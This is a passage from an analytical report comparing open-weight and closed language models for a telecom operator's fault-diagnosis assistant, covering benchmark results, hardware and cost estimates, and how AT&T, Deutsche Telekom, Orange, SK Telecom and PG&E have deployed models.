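|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognise what the engineer is asking for** | 92.7% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| **Pick out places, cells and times** | 81.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| **Check whether a reported problem is real** | 13.0% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| **Choose and call the right tools** | 45.5% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| **Diagnose the root cause** | 26.6% | 71.5% | 61.3% |
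| **Write the solution** | 4.7% | 15.0% | 30.7% |

The 15.0% in the last row comes from the smaller Qwen3 and the 30.7% from Doubao-pro. The eight models average 14%, though Xiao and colleagues summarise the result as about 30%. The open-weight models did better at diagnosis and the closed ones at writing the solution.

Some of the low scores are due to strict marking, which counted a solution only if it matched the reference answer exactly. In one example, a base station raises an alarm because fragments have built up in its radio resources. The reference answer appears to be to clear the fragments, check whether the alarm has stopped, and notify a human. One model listed only the first two steps, which an engineer might well accept. Gemini 2.5 scored 44.4% on the Chinese repair tasks and 0.5% on the English ones, a difference that probably has more to do with format than with knowledge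 of networks. The low scores still matter for an assistant that acts, because the software that carries out its commands needs them in the right format.

The models also did poorly on questions about particular wired, wireless and core network products, where nearly all scores were below 70%. The exceptions were on wireless products, where the smaller Qwen3 model scored 73.0% and the larger one 70.8%. Size alone therefore doesn't make up for manuals missing from a model's training data. An operator can supply the manuals through retrieval with either an open-weight or a closed model.

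The GSMA found a similar weakness in an earlier round of its own tests. In TeleYAML, which is not among the current seven, models had to turn an engineer's request into a valid network configuration. Powell reported in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* that the best models scored below 30, and concluded that operators should combine general models with specialised ones.

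### Where the gap matters

Without adaptation, closed models still lead on telecom tests. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out at about the same time as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the September paper, it averaged 74.0% on the tests other than TeleTables, about six points behind Gemini, and it was 22 points behind on TeleLogs.

Outside telecoms, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2026. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The gap can be wide in long, multi-step tasks, such as the simulated network attack in which Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models.

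Open-weight models' lag of some months behind closed ones matters little for answering questions about standards, where performance comes mostly from good search and a small adapted model. The lag also seems to matter little in customer support. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists scores on a simulation in which a support agent and a customer solve a phone problem together. Claude Opus 4.6 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, both score 99.3%. The test no longer separates the two kinds of model, though real customers are less predictable than simulated ones.

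For faults with a known list of causes, an adapted open-weight model is probably the better choice, as long as the operator has enough confirmed incidents to train it. The stronger closed models are more useful when a fault fits no known pattern. For example, a software update on one manufacturer's router might change how long it waits for a reply, causing another manufacturer's base station to drop connections. The model has to work out from two manuals and a log how the devices affect each other, and none of the seven Open Telco tests covers that. The closed models' advantage is likely to matter for writing repairs too, since that also takes many steps, but the older models in TeleCom-Bench were too unreliable for an operator to let any of them act alone.

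An operator can use both kinds of model. A local adapted model could handle all 20,000 daily incidents, and the operator could send the hard ones to a stronger closed model after redacting customers' details and site names. An engineer's rejection of the first proposal is a better sign that an incident is hard than the assistant's own assessment, because models estimate their confidence badly. If engineers rejected 5% of the proposals, the closed model would receive 1,000 incidents a day.

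## Cost of running a model locally, and what operators have chosen

Running a local model for all 20,000 incidents a day makes sense only if the operator can afford the machines and the staff to look after them. For this one assistant, owning the machines would probably cost less than renting the most expensive closed models but more than fifty times as much as renting the cheapest.

### How much hardware the assistant needs

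Each day the assistant reads 300 million tokens and writes 20 million, an average of about 3,470 read and 230 written per second. The operator needs enough memory to hold the model and every request in progress, and chips fast enough to keep up.

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 31 billion weights, the size of OTel 2.0, takes up 62 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 31 GB at 8 bits and 15.5 GB at 4 bits. One NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 GB, so it can hold this model at any of these precisions.

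Some larger models need far more memory but little more computation. Hugging Face's *A.X K2 GGUF* describes a model from the South Korean operator SK Telecom that uses only 33 billion of its 688 billion weights for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. At 8 bits each, the weights alone would fill five H200 chips, but each token takes about as much arithmetic as on the 31-billion-weight model.

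Each request needs memory of its own too. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each word it writes. Suppose the 31-billion-weight model has 60 layers and stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per layer at two bytes each:

memory per request = 2 × 60 × 1,024 × 2 bytes × 16,000 tokens ≈ 3.9 GB

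If each answer takes a minute, about 14 requests are in progress at any time, and together they need 55 GB of memory. One H200 has room for that and the model weights.

The operator can estimate the computing speed it needs by counting two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The assistant's average load is then 2.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. An H200 has a theoretical peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, the average load would occupy a little over half of one chip.

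Average load is a poor guide to hardware needs because faults come in bursts. In a storm that multiplies the load by ten, 140 requests would be in progress, requiring about 550 GB of memory and six chips for the computation. A server with eight H200s, each holding its own copy of the weights, could barely handle this. The operator would want a second server at another site so that one failure doesn't stop the assistant. It can also reduce the peak by having ordinary software group the alarms from one broken link, and by diagnosing the faults that affect the most customers first.

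Storing weights at lower precision leaves more memory for requests. In *Smartening the Telecom Edge*, Powell and Ethiraj recommend it for running models on small machines near the masts. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software rounds each one to the nearest tenth, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Rounding to 4 bits can reduce it more, especially when a model reasons at length and small errors build up, but the loss depends on the model and the method. OpenAI designed its open-weight gpt-oss models for low precision. According to ActuIA's *Orange and OpenAI*, the version with about 120 billion weights runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory, which requires storing them at about five bits each or fewer.

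The operator can measure the loss on its own incidents by running the same 1,000 through both versions and counting the cases where only one is right. If the 16-bit version alone is right in 20 cases and the 4-bit version alone in 10, the measured loss is one percentage point, or 200 diagnoses a day. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the operator should test more incidents before deciding.

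### Comparing the bills

For a hosted model, with prices in dollars per million tokens:

monthly cost = 30 × (300 × price of tokens read + 20 × price of tokens written)

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, so the assistant would cost $96,000 a month. The same work on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, would have cost $120,000. Price cuts like this one help customers who rent, but not an operator that has already bought its machines.

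The cost of running a model locally is harder to estimate because prices for machines and staff vary widely. If each of the two servers costs $400,000 and lasts four years, the pair costs $16,700 a month. Power adds $3,200 if each server draws 10 kilowatts, cooling takes half as much again, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Three specialists at $15,000 a month each, including overheads, add $45,000. The total is about $65,000 a month, more than two thirds of it for staff.

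The table uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's price lists. Its last column gives the number of incidents per day at which the local servers cost the same as the hosted model.

| Hosted model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Monthly cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | $10 / $50 | $120,000 | 10,800 incidents a day |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | $8 / $40 | $96,000 | 13,500 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $4 / $20 | $48,000 | 27,100 |
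| **GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5** | $2 / $10 | $24,000 | 54,200 |
| **GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5** | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1,200 | Beyond the two servers' capacity |

The claim that owning machines is cheaper at hundreds of millions of tokens a day therefore holds only against the top models. Compared with the cheapest models, even a server running at full capacity day and night would save little. It would handle 200,000 incidents a day for about $10,000 a month, excluding staff, while GPT-6 Luna would do the same work for $12,000.

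Contract details change the hosted bill. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed and cached. If 3,000 of each prompt's 15,000 tokens are fixed instructions, caching them saves up to $16,200 a month on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait, which would suit a nightly review of old incidents but not a live outage. Anthropic adds 10% to keep Fable 5.2's processing in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for its data-residency service.

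Reasoning can cost much more than any of these. Developers charge for the text a model writes while working out its answer, even if the customer sees only a summary. If Fable 5.2 wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning for each incident, the bill would double to $192,000. A local model that wrote as much reasoning would hold each request in memory several times longer, so the two servers could no longer handle a tenfold storm.

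### Staff and idle machines

Staffing affects the local cost more than server prices do. If the servers cost $600,000 each, the local total would rise to about $73,000 a month. If the operator needed six specialists instead of three, it would rise to $110,000, and only GPT-6 Astra would cost more than running the model locally.

Keeping one person on duty at every hour of the week takes about five people, once holidays and sickness are counted. A telecom operator already has such a rota for its other servers, and those staff can restart a model or switch to the second site. The extra staff are language model specialists who tune the serving software, test patches, prepare training data and investigate strange answers. An operator that rents a model also has to validate new versions and check the quality of answers, so a cost comparison should count only the staff that running a model locally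 would add.

The assistant would use about 5% of the two servers' capacity on an average day. Other work could fill the rest, and the cost per token would fall sharply:

| Work on the two servers | Tokens a month | Share of capacity | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The fault-diagnosis assistant alone** | 9.6 billion | 5% | $6.77 |
| **Five times as much work** | 48 billion | 25% | $1.35 |
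| **Ten times as much work** | 96 billion | 50% | $0.68 |

At the assistant's mix of input and output, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cost $2.50 per million tokens. An operator with five assistants of this size would therefore pay less for its own servers than for either model, as long as the same three specialists could look after all five. Above half of capacity, the operator would no longer have a full spare server. A small operator with a single assistant would usually save money by renting, and it could also rent an open-weight model from a host that spreads the cost of machines and staff over many customers.

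Small differences in accuracy can outweigh all these costs. If a model is one percentage point less accurate and each of its 200 extra errors a day wastes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, the loss is $90,000 a month, more than the entire cost of the local servers. The operator should therefore test the cheap hosted models, the expensive ones and its local candidate on its own incidents, and compare prices only after it knows which make fewer mistakes.

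### AT&T's move towards open models

AT&T uses enough tokens to make its own arrangements worthwhile. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* reports that AT&T's daily use grew from around 8 billion tokens last year to more than 45 billion, about 140 times the invented assistant's load. Mark Austin, a vice president in AT&T's Data Office, expects 25% to 40% of tokens to go through open models this year. The company is aiming for 65% to 70%.

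GSMA Intelligence argues that sending every query to a large frontier model would be "financially ruinous" at 45 billion tokens a day. With the assistant's mix of input and output tokens, that volume would cost about $205 million a year at GPT-6 Astra's prices and about $41 million at GPT-6 Sol's. The higher figure would pay for a large team of engineers, but it would not ruin a company with annual revenue above $120 billion.

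Austin says that open models, routing and fine-tuning have kept AT&T's costs relatively flat. Open models can't account for all of that. If 40% of the tokens had moved to models that cost nothing, the remaining 60% would still be more than three times last year's total. Much of the savings must have come from falling prices, caching and cheaper closed models. AT&T has not published the figures needed to separate these effects.

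AT&T is also moving existing work to open models. It has about 150 AI uses in production, and those that run on closed models deployed over a year ago account for about a quarter of its tokens. Austin estimates that open models are six to ten months behind closed ones, so an open model should now be able to do a job that a closed model could do more than a year ago, perhaps with some changes to the prompt. This reasoning is sound for jobs that haven't become harder since, but each use needs its own tests, because a model that has caught up on average may still be worse at a particular job.

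AT&T found seven uses that didn't need generative AI. Most of them sorted things into a few categories, so its engineers replaced the language models with ordinary machine learning. The fault-diagnosis assistant could also do some steps without a language model. For example, a database query can check whether an alarm falls within planned maintenance.

For the rest, AT&T built a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. The router can start with an open model and pass the request to a premium one when needed. AT&T's engineers score its choices on thousands of test tasks. It also factors in each cloud's prices and whether a model has already cached the conversation, which Austin says routers on the market usually ignore.

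Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of context on GPT-6 Astra. Reading them from the cache costs 10 cents per step. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much per token but has no cached copy, so the first step after a switch costs 25 cents, including the charge for writing to the cache, and each later step costs 2 cents. Excluding the cost of the answers, switching saves money only if at least three steps remain. The fault-diagnosis assistant doesn't have this problem because each incident starts a new prompt and only the fixed instructions are worth caching.

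AT&T does not necessarily run its open models locally. GSMA Intelligence describes the infrastructure behind OTel 2.0 as a hybrid that draws on several large cloud companies. Besides its own models, AT&T has deployed Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron, and it plans to try Meta's Glimmer. Politics also influences its choice of models. Austin says the company looks at all models, including DeepSeek, but has mostly focused on American ones.

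AT&T trained OTel partly to give its staff experience with large groups of chips and with fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a company of its size, though a smaller operator could get much of the benefit by downloading OTel.

### Deutsche Telekom, Orange and SK Telecom

Deutsche Telekom has gone furthest with closed models. OpenAI's *How Deutsche Telekom is rewiring telecommunications with AI* (2026) reports more than 50,000 monthly users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API at the group, which has more than 200,000 employees. It also describes live translation and summaries of phone calls.

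Deutsche Telekom's stated reasons for the partnership include OpenAI's leading research and the familiarity of ChatGPT, but not cost per token. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week when the partnership began, and Deutsche Telekom argues that this familiarity helps companies adopt AI faster. That makes sense for a tool meant for a large office workforce, where staff will ignore software they dislike.

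OpenAI published the Deutsche Telekom results to promote its products, and they measure use rather than money saved or faults fixed. AI tool usage at the company rose by 546% in the first half of 2026, to about six and a half times its starting level, which may have been low. The case is also weak evidence for using OpenAI in network operations, because OpenAI credits that work to "various partners". According to TelecomTV's *DT teams up with OpenAI to develop new services*, the agent that monitors Deutsche Telekom's radio network was a joint project with Google Cloud.

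The French operator Orange uses both closed and open-weight models. Orange (2025) announced that it would run gpt-oss on machines ranging from its large data centres in France to small servers on its own sites. It wanted complete control over sensitive network data, including when AI helps diagnose complex faults, and it has to comply with different national rules in 26 countries. It also expected to save money and energy by making smaller versions for particular jobs.

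Orange had another reason to run models locally in Africa. Mobile Europe's *Orange backs inclusive AI with OpenAI rollout* quotes its chief AI officer, Steve Jarrett, as saying that Orange has data centres in African countries where public clouds "won't exist for many years". An operator in those countries has to run a model locally or send its data abroad. Orange also planned to fine-tune gpt-oss in African languages that other models handle badly.

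Orange built a platform for office work, called Live Intelligence, to stop employees from using unapproved AI tools, and more than 90,000 of them now use it. According to RCR Wireless News' *We have some muscle*, Orange hosts the platform in its own private cloud, and users can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. In TM Forum's *How Orange is realizing value from AI*, Jarrett says he wants to avoid getting stuck with one family of models because it is hard to pick winners.

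Jarrett expected AI to generate €300 million of value for Orange in 2025, which was the company's own target. The figure covers all kinds of AI in customer service, networks, efficiency and new revenue, and Jarrett says a lot of the value comes from simple forms, such as predicting which offer will appeal to a customer. It therefore can't show whether running gpt-oss locally has been worth the cost.

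SK Telecom trained its own model, A.X K2, and published the weights. In its announcement, the company claims that the model matches or beats Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tests of mathematics and Korean. SK Telecom ran the comparison itself, but anyone can download the model and check the results.

Few operators could copy SK Telecom, because the project is part of a Korean government programme to develop national models. Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* reports that the previous version was meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology and lower costs for local industry. SK Telecom's *A.X LLM Series* lists the company's own uses of its models as call summaries, customer-service chatbots and searches of internal documents. A lighter version of A.X K2 also now runs in its consumer AI service. These uses show that an operator can offer customers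 its own model, but none involves diagnosing network faults.

### An assistant inside a nuclear plant

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) chose to run a search tool locally at Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, for confidentiality. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), PG&E installed eight NVIDIA H100 chips at the plant to run the tool, which comes from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The tool has no cloud access, so sensitive documents stay on site. It uses open-source search models that Atomic Canyon developed with a government laboratory to handle nuclear industry vocabulary.

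The tool finds and summarises documents and has no part in running the reactors. If it fails, workers go back to searching databases and paper files. A telecom operator also needs this kind of fallback. The first users searched only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in the third quarter of 2025.

PG&E estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on such searches, the work of roughly eight people. If the tool halved that time and an hour cost $100, it would save $750,000 a year, enough to pay for the machines fairly quickly. But both the hours and the expected saving are PG&E's own figures from before the full rollout. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* also reports the company's promise of significant cost savings, without measurements. Eight chips are a lot for a document search used by one plant's staff,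 so they may well be idle most of the time. If so, PG&E has been willing to pay for idle hardware to keep its documents on site.

### Which requests go where

The hypothetical operator could divide its work much as AT&T does, with added rules for handling data. The router should check what a prompt contains before it checks how hard the fault is, because a difficult incident can also be the most confidential.

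| Request | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Check with a fixed answer, such as whether an alarm falls within planned maintenance** | Ordinary software | Exact, and uses no tokens |
| **Customer ticket to be turned into a form** | Small local model with no access to network data | Keeps customers' details on site and hidden instructions away from the diagnosing model |
| **Routine fault** | Local model adapted to the operator's faults | Alarms and network settings stay on site, and the servers have capacity to spare |
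| **Log containing an intruder's commands** | Local model | A hosted service's filters may block it |
| **Fault whose first diagnosis an engineer rejected** | Strongest hosted model, with customers and sites redacted | Needs more reasoning than a small model can do |
| **Hard fault that would still reveal the network's layout after redaction** | Senior engineer, with the local model's help | Too sensitive to send out |
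| **Any fault while both local servers are down** | Small hosted model for redacted prompts, engineers for the rest | Costs about $40 a day even at full load |

About 1,000 incidents a day go to the hosted model. These are hard cases, so assuming it writes 10,000 tokens on each, an incident would cost 52 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, and the monthly bill would be $15,600. Including the local servers, the total would be about $81,000 a month.

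An operator could also rent both models for about $17,000 a month, using Claude Haiku 5.5 for the first diagnosis and Fable 5.2 for the hard cases. Running a model locally costs $64,000 more, but it keeps the network data confidential, prevents a supplier from switching the model off and lets the operator adapt it. Hosted closed models are becoming harder to adapt, as OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down.

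If fine-tuning on the operator's own incidents made the local model just one percentage point better than Haiku 5.5 at first diagnoses, it would save engineers' time worth more than the extra $64,000. If the two models were equally accurate, the operator would have to decide whether confidentiality and independence are worth about $770,000 a year.
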